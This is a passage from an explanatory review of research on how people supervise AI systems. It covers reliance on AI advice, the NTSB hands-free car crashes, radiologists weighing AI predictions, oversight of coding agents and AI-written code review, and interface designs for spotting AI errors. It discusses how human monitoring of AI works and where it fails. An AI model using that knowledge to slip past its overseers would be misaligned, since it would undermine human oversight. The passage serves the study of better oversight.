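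Neither analysis shows that misjudged predictability causes the shortfall. People could also fall short of a better AI because they dislike it and ignore it, or because they aren't paying attention. The experiments had no human adviser, so we can't tell whether people would use a more accurate colleague's advice any better.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people aren't told how often an AI is right, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each date, the workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were correct.

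For each of the first 20 dates, most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. The model agreed with this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the group, but it was right on 70% of them in every group. The workers then judged ten more dates, chosen because people were unsure about them, and every group saw the same model predictions. When the model disagreed with their initial answer, workers in the 100% agreement group switched to its answer more often than those in the 40% group (d = 0.49). They followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

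If your own judgment is good, an AI that often agrees with you is probably good too. But the workers' majority prediction had been right on only 14 of the first 20 dates, so a model that agreed with it on all 20 was wrong on the same six. The workers couldn't know this because they got no feedback on their own accuracy.

In a second experiment with 466 workers, the researchers revealed the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. Workers then relied on the model according to its accuracy, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that an overall accuracy figure can help people judge a model's reliability, though it does little to help them judge how predictable the model is.

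People also discount advice from other people who disagree with them, and Lu and Yin took their idea from research that found this. The habit may do more harm with an AI if people use it for questions they can't check, but Lu and Yin's experiments didn't compare AI and human advisers.

### Do people rely on AI too much or too little?

Whether people rely on an AI too much or too little can depend on whether one compares error rates or counts cases. Based on the lander figures, a supervisor watching the AI would miss 46% of failures and take over needlessly on 38% of good landings, which suggests too much reliance. But the number of cases suggests too little, with 23 needless takeovers and 18 missed failures. At the same rates, if only 5 landings in 100 failed, the supervisor would miss about 2 failures and take over needlessly about 36 times. As an AI becomes more reliable, people have more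 chances to reject it when it is right and fewer to accept it when it is wrong.

Three recent studies measured the two kinds of error separately. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. According to the paper, the teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper also says that teams adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time, which doesn't fit its other figures.

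Both rates are low, but under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs repeated the team's own wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Agreement seems to have misled these expert players as it did Lu and Yin's workers, though here an AI could agree with a second AI as well as with the players' own opinion.

On other questions in the tournament, the AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer lost the team points and its chance at the question. Teams faced a decision closer to a supervisor's: they could mute an AI for the rest of the game, in effect taking the decision to answer away from it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Gor and colleagues compared when teams muted with the best time to do so, judged with every question and answer known in advance. Teams muted later than this 73% of the time and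 earlier 18% of the time. The early decisions were further from the best time, by about 10 questions in a round of 20.

Muting late is partly unavoidable, because a team has to see an AI make mistakes before it has a reason to mute it, as it would with a new human teammate. The teams still achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But the result shows that late intervention can be the more common error even among motivated experts, while early intervention wastes more of what a good AI could have contributed.

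What an AI shows people can affect whether they rely on it too much or too little. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker had low confidence. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Showing people its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right but significantly lowered it when the fact-checker was wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not reduce it when the fact-checker was wrong.

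People who never saw the fact-checker still misjudged 38.5% of the sentences it got wrong, because those sentences were hard. A study without an unaided group could mistake all such errors for over-reliance. Jain and colleagues also found that the balance changes with practice. In a later round, when people had become better at checking facts alone, a display that included the verdict and the AI's confidence lowered their overall accuracy.

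In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested lay people and GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long texts, facts and deception. On questions where the model had low confidence, some people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. The suggestions made people better at using correct answers but did little to help them catch wrong ones. By Jain and colleagues' definition this isn't over-reliance, although the researchers describe it that way, because people did no worse on the model's errors than they had without the suggestions.

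People are most likely to rely too much on an AI when it gives a persuasive verdict on something they can't easily check, and too little when they are confident in their own answer and something else seems to confirm it. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, some of the strongest teams relied on AI too little and some of the weakest too much, although nine teams are too few to establish a pattern. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices, so most of what researchers know about inappropriate reliance may not apply to experienced staff.

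### Is a more reliable AI worth being less predictable?

The AI and the human operator in the lander experiment were equally reliable, but an organization usually adopts an AI because it expects better results. An AI that rarely fails may be the right choice even if nobody can predict its failures.

In the lander example, if L is again 1.5 times c, an AI that reduced failures from 40 to 25 in 100 landings would do better unsupervised than the human operator does with a supervisor who acts on their own predictions. That supervisor misses 13.6 failures and makes 18.1 needless takeovers, for a total loss of 38.6c, while the AI's 25 crashes would bring a loss of 37.5c. If L were ten times c, the best of the three policies with the human operator would be to take over every time, for a loss of 60c, and an unsupervised AI would have to crash fewer than 6 times to do better.

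Xu and colleagues' results point in the same direction. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the people they tested was right 49.9% of the time. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. This implies that when only one of them was right, it was the model about three-quarters of the time. To gain by overruling the model, people would need to be good at recognizing the questions that they got right and it got wrong. Even recognizing all of them would raise accuracy only to about 78%.

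An automated rule can also decide when to use the AI's answer and when to use a person's. Xu and colleagues used confidence scores from the model and from people to choose between their answers, which raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, too small a gain for their study to detect reliably. Jain and colleagues used only the AI's confidence and gained 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, because their AI fact-checker's confidence was a better guide to its errors. People may therefore still be able to manage an AI they can't predict if its confidence is informative.

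But average accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people came closest to the model on some of the questions about deception, and slightly beat it on one set of them. Someone overseeing an AI would especially want to catch errors on these questions, where the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An organization that removed people because of the overall score would lose their help where it might be most valuable.

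The less reliable of two systems can also be the better choice. For example, one AI might fail without warning on 5 of 100 landings, while another fails on 15, of which a supervisor catches 12 but also takes over needlessly on 8.5 others. If L is the harm from a crash and c is the harm from a needless takeover, the total harm is 5L with the unpredictable AI when nobody takes over, and 3L + 8.5c with the predictable one. The predictable AI is therefore better when L is more than 4.25 times c, unless crashes are so harmful that the supervisor should fly every landing.

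This requires much better prediction than the students managed. If a supervisor foresaw the second AI's failures only as well as the students foresaw the human operator's, they would miss 5.1 of the 15 failures and take over needlessly about 26 times. The supervisor would then lose more craft than the first AI loses unsupervised, even before counting the burden of the takeovers.

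## What happens when people supervise AI in cars, clinics and software work?

The students in the lander experiment saw 8 failures in every 20 landings and had no other task besides watching. A driver whose car steers itself may go months without seeing it fail. A radiologist may never find out whether the AI was right about a patient, and a programmer may have more AI-written code than they have time to check. Researchers have rarely measured how these supervisors would do with a human operator in the AI's place, so the evidence from real work is mostly about reliance and intervention, with little about the predictability gap.

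### Cars

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate on a highway while the driver watches the road and takes over if the system misses something. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. It turns the driver from an operator into a supervisor.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the problem with having people supervise automation in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate as much of a job as they can and leave the rest to a person. That person no longer gets regular practice but has to perform well at short notice when something goes wrong. The rest of the time, they have to watch a system that rarely needs intervention, which is exhausting. Bainbridge argued that people in this position need more training than they did before automation.

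Human-factors researchers call a closely related effect the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone watching a car steer itself doesn't constantly use information about where nearby cars are, as they would if they were steering. Their picture of the road goes out of date, and they have to rebuild it before they can act. Their driving skills may also fade, and watching gives them few chances to learn how the system works. The same problem affected people supervising autopilots long before it affected people supervising AI.

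One evening in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode. It did not brake or swerve before hitting a Honda stopped in the lane ahead, and the Honda's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated this crash and another that happened in Philadelphia eight days later. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs what the drivers could have seen and where they were looking.

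The San Antonio driver had a clear view towards the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for a total of about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He spent most of the remaining time looking at the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The car had twice alerted him to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash.

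People need time to react after they look up. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving in which a hazard appeared just after drivers returned their eyes to the road. After glancing at something inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took two seconds on average to respond. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. At its speed, the Ford would travel about 220 feet during a two-second response and roughly another 190 while braking hard to a stop. The driver therefore had to notice the Honda a little under four seconds before reaching it, so he had about eight seconds to notice it.

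The driver responded quickly enough when the car gave him a specific instruction. Earlier in the trip, it had twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel as it switched out of hands-free mode, and both times the system detected his hands within two seconds. But before the crash, he had to work out for himself that the car was about to fail.

The NTSB also points to the driver's expectations. On a nearly empty highway at night, people expect the lane ahead to keep moving. In one laboratory study, where half of the road scenes contained a hazard, people judged the scenes with 80% accuracy after less than half a second of video. In another, where only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. In signal detection terms, rare hazards probably raise the driver's threshold for deciding that a hazard is present, which would lower the hit rate even if sensitivity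 stayed the same.

His expectations of the car are less certain. He declined to speak to investigators, though he had told Ford's representatives that he was definitely paying attention to the road. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the system. It based this on where he looked, the earlier alerts, and evidence that he understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limits were.

It would have been hard for any driver to know that above 65 mph, the car's cruise control doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking on a highway is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention this limit. Ford said it also wouldn't expect automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to work against a stationary vehicle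 at highway speed in the dark.

The failure was therefore fairly predictable for an engineer at Ford but very hard for a driver to foresee. A driver who has often had the car slow down behind moving traffic would expect it to stop for a parked car, because any person who can do the first can do the second. This would be human projection, although nobody knows whether the San Antonio driver reasoned this way.

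The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, is weaker evidence about expectations because the driver was also well over the alcohol limit and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The car's camera recorded her as facing the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash, but an image shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. A monitoring system that only checks where the driver's eyes point would classify her as attentive.

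It is hard to find out how often such systems fail. US manufacturers must report serious crashes that involve partial automation. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker reported more than 99. Much of the difference probably comes from how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmitted the information in 83% of its cases, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The counts also don't include how many miles people drove with the systems on, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

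The NTSB also cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. The study covered BMW and Nissan models from 2013 to 2019, and newer hands-free systems may differ. Drivers may have offset a safety benefit from the automation by paying less attention, or the automation may have made no difference.

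None of this evidence compares supervising a car with supervising a human driver. A fair comparison would be a driving instructor who sits beside a learner and has a second brake pedal. In both crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles, though one of these drivers then lost control and hit a barrier. But both drivers were steering their own cars rather than supervising.

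### Clinics

Unlike drivers, who have seconds to react, radiologists have minutes to decide, but they don't necessarily use an AI well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For some patients, they saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients.

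Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that if you picked one patient with a condition and one without, the AI would give the patient with the condition a higher probability 85% of the time. The best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

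When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent. More information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgments badly.

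Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a formula for updating beliefs. In simplified form:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from one's own reading)

Odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reasoner would set both weights, b and d, to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave their own reading about the right weight but gave the AI too little, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

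To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a condition is as likely as not, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow that makes it four times as likely to be present as absent. The AI also gives odds of four to one, based on the same shadow. Its opinion adds no new evidence, so the odds should stay at four to one, or 80%. Treating the two opinions as independent would raise the odds to 16 to one, or 94%. A radiologist who does this but gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) ends up at eight to one, or 89%. In this case, trusting the AI too little partly makes up for counting the shadow twice. When the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, trusting it too little only wastes information.

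If radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its help would still improve their diagnoses, though by less than it could. The AI can make their diagnoses worse because they also treat its opinion as independent of their own. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, while radiologists make these mistakes, it would be best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from having a radiologist and the AI work together.

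In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. They could know that it was reliable overall and still not know which of its predictions should change their minds. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong mental model of the AI.

The experiment didn't include a second opinion from another radiologist, so we can't tell whether people would handle a colleague's reading any better. They might not, since economists have found that people also double-count overlapping information in experiments without AI.

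A study of mammograms seems to point the other way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

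The mammogram and chest X-ray studies measured different things, so they may not conflict, even though the first appears to show too much trust in AI and the second found too little. People who give a good adviser the right weight will still follow some of its mistakes, so a drop in accuracy on those mistakes doesn't prove that they trusted it too much overall. The form of the advice may matter too, because the mammogram readers saw a definite grade, which is easier to adopt whole than a probability. Experience gave the mammogram readers some protection against the AI's mistakes, and skill seemed to help in the same way with the bird pictures, but not in the lander game.

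Results from real breast screening are more encouraging. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, researchers compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which an AI scored each mammogram and sent only the riskiest to two readers. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, with 44% fewer readings and a similar share of false alarms.

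Among the clinical studies, MASAI comes closest to comparing AI with a human, because the AI took over part of a second radiologist's job. But it compared whole screening systems, so we can't tell from the number of cancers found whether radiologists caught the AI's errors or the AI made few that mattered.

### Software work

Programmers now supervise coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people do this with Claude Code, the company's agent. By default, users have to approve each action before the agent takes it. They can also let it act without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works.

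People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more, because they let it run instead of approving each step. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the 12th is a mistake. A new user who approves every step can reject the 12th without interrupting the agent. An experienced user stops the agent at the 12th step instead. The experienced user has approved nothing, but may have watched just as closely. Someone who clicks "approve" 40 times without reading has not supervised the agent.

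Approval rates are therefore hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* repeats a figure that users approve 93% of an agent's requests. Users could reach that rate by judging every request correctly, if 93% of the requests were fine, or by approving requests without reading them. Distinguishing these cases requires the hit rate, which is the share of bad requests that users refused.

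Interruptions are also weak evidence of how well people supervise AI. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had what they needed. Nobody recorded the mistakes that users failed to stop. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work, and people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who liked the tool from the start. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the company sells the product and used its own AI to classify the data.

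The same source also suggests that people supervise less as the work gets harder. When businesses used Anthropic's models through their own software, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Checking every step is less practical when there are more steps. The agent partly makes up for this by asking for help: on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This only helps if the agent is unsure at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that it may not be.

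At most companies, after a developer has watched an agent work, a colleague reviews the finished change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

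| | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more pull requests without comment. This could happen even if their trust in AI stayed the same, because people with half as much time per change will look less closely, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

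The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues note that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Doing fewer reviews was sensible if the AI's work was good enough to need less checking, but the company would have had trouble noticing if the work wasn't good enough.

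Software is the only one of the three fields in which researchers have directly compared how people supervise AI and human work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as the others to get a human review, but they drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers seem to have been somewhat more careful with them or found them harder to judge. The AI may also have been given more complex tasks, and the researchers treat the comparison as only a correlation.

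Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change (a pull request), is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

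All of these comparisons count what reviewers did, but they don't record whether reviewers expected a change to contain a bug or whether they were right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that existing studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. A lander-style test would be easy to set up with code. Reviewers could read changes written by people and by an AI, with equal numbers of bugs in each set, and predict which ones would fail.

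### What supervisors can learn on the job

Supervisors can get better at predicting an AI's errors only if they see some of them, find out that they were errors, and still remember what happened beforehand. Driving, clinical work and software work differ considerably in how much they allow this.

| | Time to decide | How often errors come up | How the supervisor finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated cars | Seconds | Rarely, at an unknown rate | At once, sometimes in a crash |
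| Reading scans | Minutes | Regularly | Often late or never |
| Coding agents | Seconds to hours | Often | Quickly if a test fails, much later if a defect is hidden |

Failures are obvious in a car, but they are too rare for drivers to learn from, and in the meantime drivers get misleading feedback about their own attention. Suppose a system misses a hazard once every 10,000 miles, and a driver looks away a tenth of the time. If the misses and the looking away are unrelated, the driver will be looking away during a miss about once every 100,000 miles, which for many people is several years of driving. Until that happens, looking away causes no harm, so the driver comes to believe it is safe.

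Radiologists see plenty of cases and have time to think about them, but they can't learn much from a disagreement with the AI if nobody establishes which was right. This is a problem for chest X-rays because few of the conditions have a definitive test. Breast screening provides better feedback, since a biopsy can settle a suspicious finding within weeks. But a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed may only be found years later, when nobody remembers the AI's score.

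Of the three groups, programmers have the best conditions for supervising AI. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they can often run the code immediately to check it. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and about a third of those interruptions supply context or corrections, they do so in roughly three of every 100 turns. The rising interruption rate could mean that users are learning to spot trouble early, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right times.

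What users learn about an AI's errors may soon be out of date. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers gained access to three new models between September 2025 and February 2026. Each may have fixed errors that users had learned to watch for and introduced new ones, whereas a human colleague rarely changes that much in five months.

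## Which interface designs help people foresee an AI's errors?

Supervisors who rarely find out which of an AI's outputs were wrong need other information, which designers usually try to put on the screen. Confidence scores, explanations and enforced pauses can all change how often people accept an AI's output, but not all of them help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

An interface design helps people foresee an AI's errors only if it raises d′, a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts 64 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. After the interface adds a warning that AI makes mistakes, the user becomes warier of every answer and accepts only 7 wrong answers, but also only 48 right ones. Over-reliance has fallen by almost half, but d′ is about 0.6 both before and after, so the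 user is no better at spotting errors.

### Showing how likely the AI is to be right

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Online workers read a few facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model that was right in 75% of cases gave its own prediction. Workers who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A score can show that a prediction is unreliable without helping the user make a better one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, for decisions to improve, people also need to know something the model doesn't.

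An AI's confidence score should be calibrated, so that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, and it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In an invented example, an AI answers 50 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 60% accuracy. Working alone, the user would get 70% of either kind right, and the user believes whatever score the AI shows.

| Score on easy questions | Score on hard questions | What the user does | Right answers (of 100) |
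|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Follows the AI on easy questions only | 80 |
| 98% | 80% | Always follows the AI | 75 |
| 65% | 40% | Never follows the AI | 70 |
| 75% | 75% | Always follows the AI | 75 |

The overconfident AI in the second row reduces the user's right answers by five, and the underconfident one in the third row reduces them by ten. A user who knew only that the AI was right 75% of the time would always follow it, so the underconfident score is worse than no score. Both badly calibrated scores still separate easy questions from hard ones, and a user who learned that a score of "80%" means the AI is right 60% of the time could get back to 80 right answers. The score in the last row is correct on average, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check.

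A fairly well-calibrated confidence score can help decide whether an AI or a person should judge a case, but it can still mislead people who see it next to the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues studied an AI fact-checker that made 50 attempts at judging each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict, and this score was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, so sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy. But when people saw the AI's verdict and confidence on such sentences, they did significantly worse than unaided people on the ones the AI got wrong, even though the display could show that confidence was low.

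One possible reason is that a user who sees that the AI is "60%" confident also needs to know how likely they are to be right themselves. Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?*, estimated both figures for each case. They built a rough model of how each person made decisions and used it to calculate how well that person would do on similar cases. Some of the 293 participants in their main experiment saw both estimates. For others, the system used the estimates to change how it presented the AI's advice, without showing them. These designs led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone. To estimate a supervisor's accuracy, a system would need a record of their past decisions with known outcomes, which many radiologists, for instance, don't have.

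In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) had 112 online workers predict salaries with a model's help, on cases chosen so that people were sure of some and unsure of others. Their confidence in their own judgment significantly affected the accuracy of their final decisions. Ignoring this can make a display look better or worse than it is, because someone who is unsure may switch to the AI's answer whatever score the display shows.

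Language models usually express confidence in words rather than numbers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

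The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from its output, so that low-confidence answers were worded as uncertain. People's confidence became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the stern warning had not achieved. But when internal confidence in a wrong answer is high, the confident wording will make the error harder to spot.

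### Explaining decisions

An explanation helps people spot errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the answer is right is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.17), or 81%, hardly more than before. If only 30% of wrong answers came with convincing explanations, that chance would be 92%. In the first case, explanations could make people much more confident while barely helping them spot errors.

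In fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with no help. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, only one display significantly raised average accuracy, from a d′ of about 0.85 to 1.18. It showed search results and quotations from websites, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose mostly because people disagreed less often with the AI's hidden verdict when that verdict was right.

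Quotations probably helped because people could check them against the sentence even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Showing the AI's reasoning led readers towards its verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. Another display gave one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This avoided over-reliance, but people did no better on sentences the AI got right, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the display.

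When people with the evidence display judged the low-confidence sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. In a later round, after people had practiced, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

Explanations can also improve people's understanding of an AI without improving their decisions. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, confidence scores were enough to improve performance, while explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the model on both self-reported and objective measures. That understanding might help later, when a person meets an unusual case or has to predict the model without seeing its output. But practice with feedback, not explanations, made people better at predicting a model that answers questions about pictures.

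Explanations may be most useful when an AI's diagnosis is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and detailed justifications in the other. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed version helped especially in those cases. Either the numbers or the justifications could have produced the improvement, since Daphne gave them together. Better performance also doesn't necessarily mean that people recognized more of Daphne's errors.

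*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) measured how people responded to wrong advice from an AI in a simulated Mars landing. Participants played a commander who decides whether a probe should follow a proposed path to the surface. All participants saw six charts about the path. Some first saw information about the conditions, including satellite positions and dust storms, and some of that group also had to answer a question about each item. Everyone made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

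In one phase, with 90 people, the AI's recommendation was right in all ten landings. All groups ended up agreeing with it about 90% of the time, so the extra information made no significant difference to the final decisions. In another phase, also with 90 people, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, which participants weren't told. People who had seen the conditions agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often, though those who knew most about the conditions still agreed with around 40% of them. People who had seen the conditions also tended to agree more with right recommendations, and they reported more effort and mental demand. Trust in the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

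This design worked because the weather caused the AI's failures. Similarly, a lander's supervisor can foresee errors if the AI fails only in crosswinds and the screen shows the wind. Dust-storm maps would not have helped if the AI had failed for a reason they didn't show. The experiment also doesn't show that people must see the conditions before the recommendation, because the comparison group never saw the conditions.

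Much of the other research measures how people feel about explanations instead. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews 20 studies of explanations, several of which found that explanations increased trust and reliance, while others found that they increased mental effort, slowed work or didn't increase trust. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heat-map explanations reduced controllers' mental workload, especially for the less experienced, but some experienced controllers preferred an AI that didn't explain itself. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that when an AI agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, people felt that they worked together better, but their performance didn't improve. Supervisors may welcome a lower mental workload and a more agreeable teammate, but neither is evidence that they will notice the AI's next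 error.

### Making the system easier to predict

Instead of explaining strange behavior, engineers can make the behavior less strange. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied this for robot arms in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They assumed that an observer expects a robot to move efficiently and judges its goal by how much of a detour its movement would be for each possible goal. In simplified form:

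chance of a goal, given the path so far ∝ prior chance × e^−detour

The detour is the distance already covered plus the shortest remaining distance to that goal, minus the shortest distance from the start.

For example, a robot hand starts midway between two cups that are equally likely to be its goal. Each cup is 5 units ahead and 1 unit to the side. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, the formula gives that cup only a 56% chance after 2 units, because the same path is only a small detour on the way to the left-hand cup. If the hand first swings well out to the right, the chance is 66% at the same point. The swing makes the whole path about 6% longer. Dragan and colleagues call movement that reveals the goal early *legible*. Their experiments with people confirmed that legible movement can differ from the movement people expect once they know the goal.

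The lander AI would have been less puzzling if its early movements had shown that it would touch down outside the flags and slide between them. But a supervisor also needs to know whether the slide will work, and legible movement, which shows what a system is trying to do, indicates this only indirectly.

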